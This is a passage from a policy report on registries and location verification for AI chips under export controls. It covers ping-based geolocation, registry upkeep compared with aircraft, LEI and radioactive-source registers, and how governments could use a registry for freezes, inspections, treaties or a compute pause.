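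Delay can only make a chip seem farther away. Congestion, indirect cables and deliberate stalling all slow the reply and so enlarge the circle where the chip might be. An owner therefore could not use delay to make a chip in Shenzhen look as if it were in Johor. Each millisecond the chip takes to sign its reply also adds 100 km to the estimated distance, unless the landmark subtracts a known signing time.

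This makes false alarms a bigger practical problem than false passes. *AI Compute Governance Verifying AI Chip Location*, an online post, gives an example in which the chip must respond to a landmark server within 6 ms. At the full speed of fibre, a chip could pass from up to 600 km away. The post assumes that real networks need 0.03 ms per kilometre, six times the minimum, so a chip at its registered location would fail if that location were more than 100 km from the landmark. The system would need trusted servers close to all the chips it covers, and the post warns that the cost might be prohibitive.

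Other estimates suggest that the cost is manageable. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Spread over a million exported chips, the higher figure is $12.50 per chip per year. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives a much lower total of under $1 million to set up a system and run it for several years, which is less than 100 of those servers would cost for six months. The under-$1 million estimate might be realistic if the checkers rented existing servers. Transformer notes that a demonstration on H100s used servers from Google's cloud.

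The distance estimate depends on the signal speed the checker assumes. Radio signals travel at nearly 300 km per ms, faster than signals in fibre, so a very cautious checker would take a 10 ms round trip to mean that the chip could be up to 1,500 km away. Some systems assume typical internet speeds to get smaller circles, but IAPS warns that an owner with a private fibre line could beat those speeds and make its chips seem closer than they are. Checkers can avoid this by using the physical limit, but then the circles are larger.

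Pings also depend on the device key staying secret. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each GPU by its hardware fingerprint instead. This method re-identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests, but it would be much harder to tell apart millions of chips of the same model as they age and change temperature.

IAPS expects that location checks combined with a central registry would make large-scale deception impractical for most adversaries other than national governments. That would be enough to catch most smugglers, but not to verify a treaty between the United States and China.

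### What the CSET study found

The most thorough comparison of these methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers five categories of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation here includes satellite positioning such as GPS, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and pings.

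The team required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. The team recommended that BIS initially let companies choose any method that meets all four.

Some methods are far more precise than pings but not secure enough to use. According to IAPS, GPS can locate a device to within about 3 to 100 metres, and nearby network equipment can locate it to within 50 to 500 metres in cities, while timing pings narrows it down only to within 10 to 1,000 km. But IAPS also says that GPS signals can be faked for about $200, and that the real signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre. Avellar warns that an owner could also fake a video inspection by staging it or using AI to generate the pictures.

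The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that passed, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect in each scenario. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

The result is striking but not surprising, because once the landmarks are running, checking another chip or repeating a check costs almost nothing, while every inspection needs people on site. The result depends on the assumptions behind the scenarios, and running 10 million of them does not correct a wrong assumption that they all share. The comparison counts diverted chips, which are what an export agency cares about, but not the unregistered chips that inspectors might find in nearby racks.

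Feldgoise said pings still have serious limitations, and the team recommended supplementing them with physical inspections, especially to follow up on suspicious results. Location checks would give BIS leads and make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise said no one can know how much smuggling they would deter.

Poor precision is a particular problem for a registry. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, puts the accuracy of pings at about 50 miles, or 80 km. A reply has to arrive within 0.8 ms to confirm that a chip is within 80 km of a landmark. At that accuracy, a ping could show that a chip is in Johor rather than Shenzhen, but not whether it is in a registered data centre or a warehouse across the road. In northern Virginia, where many data centres are close together, a company could sell its chips to a neighbour without pings detecting the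 move.

Comparing a chip's response times over weeks or months can reveal some of these shorter moves. IAPS suggests recording how long each chip normally takes to respond and investigating sudden changes. A network repair might also change the timing, but it would probably affect every chip at the site. If only 400 of a site's 2,000 chips started responding more slowly on the same night, someone may have moved them.

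### The dispute over feasibility

The chip industry has questioned whether these checks would work at scale. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups asked Congress for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before it passed a tracking law, Transformer reports. In March 2026 the association called the Chip Security Act's requirements "untested" and "potentially infeasible".

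Representative Foster says Nvidia's representatives were more confident in private, though his account is unconfirmed. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes him describing their reaction when technical safeguards came up as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster did not ask them why Nvidia had not adopted the tools voluntarily.

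Foster's account fits what Nvidia has done. The CAIS Action Fund quotes the company as saying that software-based location checks were "technically feasible to develop". Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (December 2025) reported that Nvidia had built and privately demonstrated a feature that could show which country a chip was in. Nvidia now requires overseas cloud providers to run Fleet Intelligence.

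Nvidia's public position has also changed. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone had diverted AI chips. This October, when MIT Technology Review asked whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, the company avoided the question and called diversion "a drop in the bucket" beside China's own computing power. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators on 3 December that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. His written testimony for the same hearing, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), describes Fleet Intelligence as technology "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", but adds that no company can stop smuggling alone.

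The association's claim is now hard to defend as a general statement, since the bill allows ordinary audits and Nvidia's service already works at the country level for customers who cooperate. "Untested" is fairer, because nobody has publicly shown that pings work reliably for millions of chips behind company firewalls, or that they hold up against well-funded owners who try to cheat. The trade groups also wanted proof at global scale before any requirement, but the CAIS Action Fund reasonably objects that nobody can provide it without deploying the system. BIS could start with the countries where it sees the greatest risk and expand if the false alarms are manageable.

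Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a different objection, that a chip's location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore could be serving either an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good argument against relying on location alone and for having a registry, which would also list the chip's owner and operator.

### Chips that do not answer

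A chip smuggled to Shenzhen, for example, will probably stop responding to location checks, because its new owner has no reason to connect it to a landmark (a server at a known location). Chips that have broken, lost power or gone into storage will also stop responding. Some secure data centres have no outside connection, and the Chip Security Act would let them use audits or written certifications instead.

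The registry would need a rule for when to investigate chips that don't respond to its checks. Suppose it checks a million chips a day and one in a thousand fails to respond for an innocent reason. If every missed check raised an alarm, officials would get 1,000 alarms a day, far more than they could investigate. Most of these chips would respond again after a restart or a network repair, so it would be better to raise an alarm only when a chip has not responded for a week, or when 50 chips in one building stop responding together. The owner would then have to explain the failure or admit an inspector.

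Pings and inspections work better together because pings show inspectors which chips to check. Take a site with 10,000 registered chips, of which 100 are missing and another 100 are in storage. Without pings, an inspector must check nearly 300 randomly chosen chips to have a 95 percent chance of finding one missing. With pings, the inspector knows that 9,800 chips have responded and can concentrate on the other 200. Half of those are missing, so five random checks give a 97 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. Avellar recommends a similar sequence, with pings first and video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong.

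New chips are the exception, because they have never responded to a ping. Avellar notes that pings reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse before installation. Smugglers often divert chips at this stage, so inspectors should visit warehouses more often than they would based on the CSET cost comparison alone.

Neither method can check who owns a chip. For that, Avellar recommends using software to search company filings for hidden links to restricted firms, and comparing the buyer's stated use for the chips with its actual business. The comparison is simple and could have raised questions about the Indian pharmaceutical company and the Taiwanese whisky importer. A mismatch proves nothing, since companies do change direction, but it gives the inspector a reason to visit. Avellar describes the ownership search as a screen before export, which cannot monitor a buyer afterwards,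 so a registry would have to repeat the search.

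## How quickly the records go out of date

Suppose that a registry had a correct entry for every AI chip in the world on its first day, and that everyone then stopped updating it. Four things would make it less useful:

- Listed chips would fail, move or change owners.
- Companies would install new chips that nobody had listed.
- Owners would merge, dissolve or come under someone else's control.
- Developers would learn to do with hundreds of chips what used to take thousands, so the registry's thresholds would miss holdings that mattered.

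New chips would do by far the most damage in the first two years.

### What happens to a listed chip

Chips in heavy use fail often enough to matter. While training its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta reported 419 hardware failures in 54 days, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* That works out as:

16,384 × 54 × 24 ÷ 419 ≈ 51,000 chip-hours per failure

A chip that runs all year works 8,760 hours, so this rate is about 0.17 failures per chip per year. A site with 100,000 chips would have about 47 failures a day.

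Most of these failures probably wouldn't affect a registry. An operator can fix many faults by restarting a machine or changing a cable, and the same chip stays in place. But when the manufacturer replaces a whole board, eight chip identities change at once. If one failure in ten ended that way, the share of identities that changed each year would be:

0.17 × 0.1 × 8 ≈ 0.14

After a year without reports, about 14 percent of the site's entries would list chips that were no longer there, even though nobody had sold or hidden any. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and the real number could easily be a third as large or twice as large.

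Retirement is a smaller problem for now. Large cloud companies have recently spread the cost of their servers over about five or six years in their accounts, which roughly indicates how long they expect to use them. Few AI chips are that old. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, chips more than five years old make up about 1 percent of it (1 ÷ 2.5^5). Chips from the boom that began in 2023 will start to turn five in 2028. If sales then levelled off and chips lasted five years, owners would eventually retire a fifth of the stock every year.

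Many of those chips will go to new owners before they are recycled. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* prices an A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, at $7,000, so an old chip can still be worth selling. The paper also estimates that computing power per dollar improves by 37 percent a year. At that rate, the same money buys nearly five times as much after five years. A cloud company that is short of electricity therefore has a good reason to replace its old chips, and a university might be glad to have them. There is little public data on how often owners resell AI chips, but each such sale moves chips from a company that keeps a good inventory to an owner that may not keep one.

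Smuggling adds a small share of errors that honest owners' reports will not correct.

### A registry that nobody updates

A simple model combines these errors with the growth in the number of chips. Suppose that correct entries go wrong at a rate r per year, and that the world's computing power doubles every D years. After t years:

Accuracy (share of listed entries still correct) = e^(−rt)

Coverage (share of all computing power on the list) = 2^(−t/D)

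Share of all computing power correctly listed = e^(−rt) × 2^(−t/D)

With r = 0.1 and a doubling time of nine months (D = 0.75), the results are:

After one year: 0.905 × 0.397 ≈ 36 percent

After two years: 0.819 × 0.157 ≈ 13 percent

Nearly all of this loss comes from new chips. If no entry ever went wrong, the results would still be only 40 percent and 16 percent. Entries would have to go wrong at a rate of 0.92 a year, or 60 percent in the first year, to cause as much loss as the new chips do.

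The next table varies both inputs. Each cell gives the share correctly listed after one year and then after two.

| Rate at which entries go wrong | Doubling every 9 months | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 3 years | No growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 a year | 38%, 14% | 60%, 36% | 75%, 57% | 95%, 90% |
| 0.1 a year | 36%, 13% | 57%, 32% | 72%, 52% | 90%, 82% |
| 0.3 a year | 29%, 9% | 47%, 22% | 59%, 35% | 74%, 55% |

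A registry that was complete in January 2027 would list about 53 million H100-equivalents. Two years later, with r = 0.1 and a nine-month doubling time, 43 million would still have correct entries, 10 million would have wrong ones, and about 280 million would have none. Someone could still use the registry to find four out of five chips sold in 2026, but it would be little help in finding a secret training run, because the newest chips would all be missing.

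Chip designers could send the missing production records within weeks, though these would often name only the first buyer. Correcting a wrong entry is harder, because somebody has to find out where the chip went, perhaps by tracing it through two resellers and a bankrupt start-up. Fixing the 10 million wrong entries could therefore take longer than filling in a large part of the 280 million missing ones.

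The model ignores retirements and treats an out-of-date rack number and a chip in the wrong country as equally bad. It also assumes the same error rate for every owner, though some will keep much better records than others. Suppose the five largest owners hold 71 percent of computing power and their entries go wrong at a rate of 0.03 a year, while everyone else's go wrong at 0.3. After two years, overall accuracy would be 83 percent, about the same as with r = 0.1 for everyone, but smaller holders would account for three-quarters of the errors. Chips also move in bulk, so real accuracy would fall in jumps, for example when a company sold 5,000 chips without reporting it.

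The value of r is the weakest part, because nobody has measured it for AI chips. Official audits of other registers give some idea of what to expect.

### Aircraft: making registrations expire

Aircraft, like AI chips, are expensive, have serial numbers and can be sold abroad. Owners of US-registered aircraft had long had to report sales, scrapping and changes of address. But the Federal Aviation Administration's 2010 rule, *Re-Registration and Renewal of Aircraft Registration*, estimated that about a third of the register's 357,000 aircraft records were inaccurate.

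The FAA had already tried requiring regular updates from owners. They had to file a report every year from 1970 to 1978, and from 1980 they had to file one whenever three years had passed without certain kinds of activity on an aircraft's record. Many of the forms were undeliverable, and owners never returned others. The FAA could revoke a registration, but many of its revocation orders were undeliverable too. It kept those aircraft in the database because a new owner might be flying them and it did not want to give the same number to a second aircraft. About 17,000 more aircraft had been listed as sold for over six months.

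Some commenters on the new rule suggested enforcing the old reports with fines or cancellations. The FAA replied that it already had those powers. It decided instead that every registration would expire. Owners had to register again between October 2010 and the end of 2013, then renew every three years. An owner who did nothing would lose the registration and the right to fly the aircraft.

The FAA projected how many records would be wrong with different renewal intervals. Those projections imply a value of r. If each renewal corrects an entry and errors then build up steadily until the next one, T years later, the average share of wrong entries is:

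1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ (rT)

For small values this is close to rT ÷ 2, so halving the interval roughly halves the errors.

| Renewal interval | Share of records wrong, as the FAA projected | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| None (the old system) | 36.5% | |
| 7 years | 21.7% | 0.07 |
| 5 years | 12.5% | 0.05 |
| 3 years | 5.7% | 0.04 |

Aircraft records therefore seem to go wrong at about half the rate assumed for chips. A chip registry would probably go out of date faster than the aircraft register because it has more fields to keep current. For instance, the FAA records an owner's address but doesn't need to know which hangar the aircraft is in.

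The 5.7 percent is a projection, and the change in the register's size is the clearest sign of what happened afterwards. The FAA expected the owners of at least 100,000 aircraft not to re-register them. According to FAA (2022), the total fell from 360,055 in 2010 to 286,989 at the end of 2020, a drop of 20 percent that the agency attributes mainly to the new rule. This is a net figure, since owners also registered new aircraft during those years. The drop suggests that the rule removed many dead entries, but it doesn't show how accurate the remaining ones were.

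Renewal did much less to show who controls an aircraft. Foreigners can put an aircraft on the US register through a trust with an American trustee. Partway through re-registration, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Civil Aviation Registry Lacks Information Needed for Aviation Safety and Security* (2013) examined a random sample of 68 of the 10,292 aircraft that trusts held for foreigners. It found that 37 records were missing details such as the identity of the trust's owner or the aircraft's operator, which implies about 5,600 incomplete records in all, or 54 percent. The FAA was not checking new registrations against the original ones. The report also found 130 records that shared a make, model and serial number with at least one other aircraft. In 2020 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the FAA still relied on owners' statements and told the agency to assess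 the risk of fraud.

A renewal deadline gets an owner to answer, but the answer can still be false. A company in San Jose could confirm its name and address in a chip registry on time every year without mentioning its parent company in Shenzhen.

The FAA has since relaxed the rule that improved its records. Congress told it to lengthen the renewal interval to seven years for noncommercial private aircraft. The FAA could not tell from its records which aircraft those were, so in January 2023 it lengthened the interval for all aircraft. In 2010, it had projected that the error rate would be almost four times as high with a seven-year interval as with a three-year one. In return, the FAA gained the power to demand a new form as soon as it finds a wrong entry. A chip registry could come under the same pressure, because every owner has to deal with the paperwork, but hardly anyone notices a wrong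 entry until they need it.

### Companies: codes that lapse

A registry also has to track changes in the companies that own the chips. It could identify them by their Legal Entity Identifiers (LEIs), the 20-character codes that regulators and banks use to tell companies apart. Each LEI is due for renewal every year, when its issuer rechecks the company's details. Mondaq's *LEI status requirements which may lapse and which require renewal* explains that the LEI system, which is overseen by an organisation called GLEIF, can also mark a company as "merged" or "retired". A chip registry could use these labels to learn that an owner no longer exists.

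According to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026), there were 3.1 million active LEIs at the end of June 2026, and more than 3.35 million including retired ones. About 7 percent of the total therefore belonged to organisations that had closed. The true share is probably higher, since a company that closes without reporting it may stop renewing its LEI.

Many companies stop renewing their LEIs. Only 62 percent of active LEIs were in good standing, and the other 38 percent, nearly 1.2 million, had lapsed. Lapsed records aren't necessarily wrong, and Stephan Wolf, then head of GLEIF, said in WatersTechnology's *Lapsed LEIs* that a lapsed code and its data remain valid. But nobody has checked a lapsed record in the past year, so a user cannot tell whether it is still correct.

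Whether companies renew their LEIs depends heavily on what they lose if they don't. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, explained that European rules required supervised financial firms, but not the companies they traded with, to renew their LEIs. LEI Worldwide, which sells LEIs, calculated that in April 2026 about 60 percent had lapsed in the United States and 55 percent in Britain, but only 15 percent in India, where the central bank ties them to ongoing banking obligations. GLEIF reports that 97.8 percent of LEIs in China went unrenewed, so a chip registry that relied on LEIs to track Chinese parent companies would be using mostly unchecked records.

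Ownership links are again the weakest part of the records. GLEIF says public sources fully confirm the name and address in 87.9 percent of LEI records. Where a company names a direct parent that also has an LEI, sources fully confirm only 51.2 percent of the links, and 42.6 percent rest solely on what the company said. Most companies, 89 percent, report no direct parent. The definition of a parent follows accounting rules, so a company like Fortune Global, which belonged on paper to one individual, might have no parent company to report.

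### Radioactive sources: matching both ends of a transfer

The National Source Tracking System is the system most similar to the proposed chip registry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) launched it in December 2008 to track dangerous radioactive sources used in hospitals, factories and laboratories. It identifies each source by details such as its serial number. The sender reports each shipment, and the recipient reports its arrival.

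Reports of shipment often had no matching report of arrival. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Deployment of the National Source Tracking System* (2010) describes a December 2009 report in which 106 of 560 transfers (19 percent) had gone at least six months without a record of arrival. In an April 2010 report, 242 of 1,276 transfers (also 19 percent) were at least 30 days overdue.

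NRC staff knew of no lost sources during the audit. Some recipients' reports were waiting in a backlog. Some senders had reported shipments that never took place, or sources too weak to need tracking. Other records were duplicates. If the recipient's report arrived first, the recipient had to create a placeholder for the shipment, and the sender's report then created a second record of the same shipment, which nobody would ever mark as received.

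The NRC had expected licence holders to enter their own data online, but by May 2010 only 41 percent of them had anyone with access. Nearly half of those the auditors surveyed had waited two to six months for it. Licence holders without access mostly sent faxes for a contractor to type in, and some arrived blank or illegible. In one week of April 2010, licence holders entered 48 percent of outgoing shipments online but only 28 percent of arrivals.

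A chip registry that treats an unconfirmed sale as a sign of smuggling could therefore raise many false alarms. If companies made 1,000 transfers a week and a fifth of the honest ones were still unconfirmed after a month, officials would get about 200 new false alarms every week and would soon stop looking at them. The audited system was less than two years old at the time, and a chip registry could avoid faxes by accepting files directly from companies' inventory software, but it would still need a way to match reports that arrive in the wrong order.

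Besides transfer reports, the NRC requires a yearly stock check, described in its *NSTS Annual Inventory Reconciliation*. Each January, every licence holder must compare its actual stock with the system's records, report any missing transactions, and confirm by 31 January that the list is correct. If a licence holder forgets to report a transfer, the records should therefore be corrected within about a year. The 2010 audit doesn't show how well the yearly check works, because it measured overdue transfers and gives no error rate for the reconciled lists.

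Related records can be unreliable even when the main list is in order. The tracking system takes information about licences from a separate database. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Web-Based Licensing System* (2025) found that, almost thirteen years after the database's launch, its licensing and inspection sections "do not contain quality data". World Nuclear News' *NRC rapped over gun accounting* reports that an unannounced audit also found errors in 38 to 44 percent of the NRC's records for headquarters property that had cost up to $50,000 an item, a range that includes the price of a single AI chip.

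### Thresholds that stop fitting

Even an accurate registry can list the wrong things if its thresholds are too old. Scher and Thiergart estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a task by a factor of about three each year. Ho and colleagues put the factor at about six in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). At the sixfold rate, a task that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,700 after one year, 280 after two and 46 after three.

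The time until a task that needs N chips fits under a threshold of M chips, if algorithms improve by a factor of g each year, is:

Years = ln(N ÷ M) ÷ ln(g)

For a task that needs 10,000 H100s today:

| Reporting threshold | At sixfold gains a year | At threefold gains a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megawatt per site, about 1,000 H100s | 1.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 500 kilowatts, as in the EU's energy reports, about 500 H100s | 1.7 years | 2.7 years |
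| 16 H100s, from a treaty proposal of 2025 | 3.6 years | 5.9 years |

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* examines the proposal with the strictest threshold in the table. The paper recommends a limit on memory as well as speed, because a group of older chips can have modest speed but enough memory for a large model.

Thresholds for individual chips go out of date in the opposite direction, by covering too many chips. New data-centre chips will easily exceed a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, so the registry will still include them. But gaming cards are improving too, and the RTX 4090 already exceeds that threshold. A fixed TPP threshold would gradually fill the registry with consumer hardware unless officials exempted it or raised the threshold.

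Thresholds on the size of a training run also become too high over time. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order required developers to report runs of more than 10^26 operations, and California's current law uses the same figure. With a sixfold gain in efficiency over a year, a developer could match the results of such a run with about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold.

A chip registry could still list the hardware. About 32,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their 16-bit speed would take three months to perform 10^26 operations, and even the smaller run would need more than 5,000.

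Sastry and colleagues recommend periodically reviewing which hardware any controls should cover. This is much easier if the registry already holds more data than it currently needs. If designers have registered every data-centre chip, officials can lower the threshold for frequent reports from 1,000 chips to 300 and know roughly which owners to contact. Without those records, they would need another round of backfill to add the smaller holders' chips.

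### The least upkeep that works

A registry would be usable for most purposes if it correctly listed about nine-tenths of the computing power it was meant to cover. For American-designed chips, that would take six routines:

1. **Monthly files from designers.** With a nine-month doubling time, a monthly file would keep coverage above 92 percent. With quarterly files, it would fall to 79 percent just before each delivery.
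2. **Reports of every transfer, board replacement and scrapping.** Officials would follow up any transfer for which the two parties' reports still did not match after 30 days.
3. **A yearly reconciliation by every owner and operator.** If r is 0.1, this would keep average accuracy at about 95 percent. Resellers and warehouses should do it every quarter. If their entries go wrong at 0.3 a year, an average of 14 percent would be wrong with yearly checks, but only 4 percent with quarterly ones.
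4. **A "last confirmed" date on each entry.** When the date passed, the registry would mark the entry "unconfirmed" and keep the last holder's name. The FAA similarly holds a cancelled aircraft number for five years, partly because the aircraft may still be flying.
5. **A yearly audit of about 400 random entries.** If 10 percent of entries were wrong, this would measure the error rate to within about 3 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if errors came in batches. Officials could then replace the guess for r with a real number.
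6. **A yearly review of the thresholds.**

In the model, monthly files and yearly reconciliation keep an average of about 92 percent of chips correctly listed, compared with 36 percent after one year of neglect. This assumes that everyone complies and that new chips reach their owners with the right paperwork.

For a standby registry, the harder assumption is that owners will keep confirming their entries. The FAA could get owners to renew because an unregistered aircraft may not fly. A standby registry cannot forbid the use of unregistered chips without becoming a restriction itself, so it is closer to the LEI system, where more than a third of records have lapsed. The government could fine owners who don't confirm their entries, and BIS could refuse new export licences to companies whose confirmations are overdue. India's low lapse rate suggests that companies are more likely to renew a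 record when it is tied to something they already need.

Even partial compliance would be useful if the registry clearly marked unconfirmed entries. If owners of 60 percent of the chips reconciled their entries every year and the rest never did, about 87 percent of entries would still be correct after three years, with r = 0.1. Nearly four-fifths of the errors would be among the entries marked "unconfirmed", so inspectors would know to start there.

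An agency that could not manage all six routines should keep the designers' monthly files and add one report when each chip is first installed. The files alone would show that the chips existed, but many entries would name a server maker that had already sold them. The H100 in the Ohio example had three owners in its first ten weeks and then stayed with the same company for more than five years. A report at installation would update the chip's record just as its ownership was about to become stable.

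## What authorities could do with a registry later

Officials would need separate legal powers to act on a registry, and each action would depend on some of its fields more than others. The most detailed plans come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, California, that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, or AI much better than people at every mental task. Scher and Thiergart wrote their report there, and Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of the mechanisms for their "Compute Pause Button" from that report, so agreement between these plans is weak evidence that they would work.

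### Seven actions, from mildest to most severe

| Action | Fields that matter most | Accuracy needed | Power the registry does not supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact the operators of large clusters | Operator, site, model, status | The right operator for nearly every large site | None for a warning; an emergency power for an order |
| Freeze transfers | Chip identity, legal owner, dated transfers | The right holder on the day of the freeze | A ban on sales and leases |
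| Target inspections | Chip identity, site, status | The right building | A right of entry |
| Cap each owner's holdings | Model, legal owner, beneficial owner | Complete holdings for anyone near the cap | A law that sets the cap and deals with any excess |
| Fit security hardware | Chip identity, model, site | Nearly every chip, with its server | A duty to admit technicians and accept the changes |
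| Move chips to monitored sites | Chip identity, legal owner, site, transfers | Every chip, before and after the move | A power to compel the move, and money for compensation |
| Check declarations under a treaty | Chip identity, model, site, status | Good enough to convince a rival government | The treaty, and national laws to carry it out |

Authorities making an emergency call need the registry to list the right operator for a site with 100,000 chips, but a few wrong entries for individual chips would hardly matter. The eight fields also don't include a telephone number that somebody answers at night, so operators of large sites should have to supply one.

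A freeze would stop owners from selling or moving chips while a government decided what to do next. It would need an exception for repairs. An owner could try to evade the freeze by dating a sale to the day before, which is another reason to record when each report arrived. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's draft treaty, would require permission at all times. Countries would give 14 days' notice of every planned transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad, and a new international body would have to approve it.

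For inspections, a registry would mainly help officials decide which sites to visit. Some errors in it would be tolerable, because the purpose of a visit is to find them. But the registry would not give officials the right to enter, and if an owner refused entry, an American inspector would usually need a warrant.

Even with better records, a cap on each owner's holdings would limit Microsoft and Amazon but have little effect on OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent their chips. It would also spread chips among more owners, while most plans for monitoring AI try to concentrate them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) recommends restricting direct purchases by small buyers, who would rent from large cloud companies instead.

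### Fitting hardware to chips already sold

Security hardware would let authorities control chips as well as list them. Scher and Thiergart, for example, propose adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof case to existing chips. The processor could prove where the chip is, count its operations or stop it when a licence runs out. If somebody tried to open the case, the chip would destroy itself.

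Technicians would need to find every chip and know its model, because a case designed for one board may not fit another.

MIRI wrote a second draft treaty for the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The notes to its *Article V Chip Consolidation* cite an estimate that sufficiently secure mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, and that new chips with the mechanisms might take another four years to spread. MIRI is "optimistic" that technicians could instead fit the mechanisms to existing chips in one to two years, if somebody was already tracking the chips. On those figures, tracking would save two to three years. This is one of the few published estimates of a registry's value, but it is a guess by an organization that wants a registry.

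Changing the chips' software would be quicker. Under offline licensing, each chip would have a budget of operations and would stop, or slow down severely, when it ran out. The owner would then need a new licence, which could arrive on a physical device if the data centre had no internet connection. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that this could be ready within a year. Ansari notes that H100s already have operation counters for finding faults, which designers could adapt for licensing, but considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat.

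Owners can also decline a software update. Officials could use attestation to find the chips still running the old version, but they would need a law to make the owners update them.

### Moving chips and checking a treaty

Under MIRI's draft treaty, countries would have 120 days to put every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored building. Sites with over 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they were, once inspectors had added cameras and other security. Clusters below 1,000 would move to larger sites. Owners would keep their chips and use them remotely. Governments could offer owners cheap electricity or buy their chips, including broken ones that somebody might otherwise repair and use in secret.

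Each chip would have to be checked against the registry before and after the move. If a university sent 400 chips and the monitored site received 392, somebody would have to find the missing eight-chip server. Space could be a bigger obstacle. According to the notes to the second draft, governments might first have to build more data-centre capacity. For the United States, Scher and colleagues suggest using eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use. The Constitution requires fair compensation, and ownership records would show whom to pay.

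A national registry helps a government check companies, but under a treaty another country has to check the government, which could falsify its own registry. MIRI's draft treaty would require each country to submit a register of its clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register would give each cluster's location and network connections, along with the type, number and, where available, identifiers of its chips. It wouldn't have to list owners, since the country itself would be answerable. A registry with all eight fields could supply nearly all of this information, but not the network connections, which affect how well the chips can work together on one model.

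Other records could provide an independent check on a country's declarations. For example, American exporters' sales to China should roughly match the American chips that China declares. The draft treaty would also let inspectors from other countries examine samples of sales data, and would require a certificate for every chip that a country destroyed. If a country left the treaty, it would have 12 months to remove or disable its clusters, and inspectors could use its last register as a checklist.

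The draft also provides for challenge inspections, short-notice visits to suspicious sites. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a council would approve them by unanimous consensus, with the United States and China as its first members. Under that wording, either country could block a visit to its own sites, though each would still have its own intelligence agencies. Barnett warns that governments might also refuse to list chips in military data centres.

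The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for this kind of exchange in 1991, when they agreed to share the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons, and kept the details classified. But the AI treaty drafts are still far from negotiable texts. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, describes itself as an illustrative example not written by policymakers. A smaller step could come sooner. Barnett suggests that the United States and China exchange the locations of major data centres while they are still building trust, and a standby registry could supply the American locations.

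### A pause within 72 hours

Suppose that in January 2029 the US government orders every cluster in the country above 1,000 H100-equivalents to pause within 72 hours. It first has to decide what counts as a pause. Officials could let operators keep serving customers and take their word that training had stopped, or require them to switch the chips off. Barnett treats switching off as a last resort because it also stops useful work, but a shutdown is much easier to check. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that an operator can cut the power to every chip at a site from a single place.

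The two-year-old registry in the table was complete in January 2027, and nobody has updated it since. The ten-day figure comes from MIRI's timetable, and the other times are rough inferences.

| Step | Current registry | Two-year-old registry | No registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the clusters | Within an hour | Old sites within an hour; newer ones from sales records and satellite images | The largest on day 1; the rest by day 10 at best |
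| Reach the operators | Day 1 | Day 1 where the operator has not changed | Day 1 for well-known companies |
| Confirm that the chips are off | Days 2 and 3, from power readings and visits | The same, but only for known sites | The same, with no list of chips for comparison |
| Pursue clusters that do not respond | From day 2 | Slowly, because the chips may have been sold or scrapped | Weeks or months |

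Under MIRI's timetable, authorities would monitor all clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day of a treaty, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. This assumes they were already tracking clusters above 1,000 before the treaty began. A government with no list would probably need longer than ten days to start monitoring those clusters.

Even without a registry, officials could reach most of the computing power quickly. If the five largest owners still had 71 percent of it, five telephone calls would cover that share. The upkeep described earlier would keep about 92 percent of chips correctly listed, so a current registry would raise the total to:

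71 + (0.92 × 29) ≈ 98 percent

After two years of neglect, only about 13 percent of computing power would be correctly listed:

71 + (0.13 × 29) ≈ 75 percent

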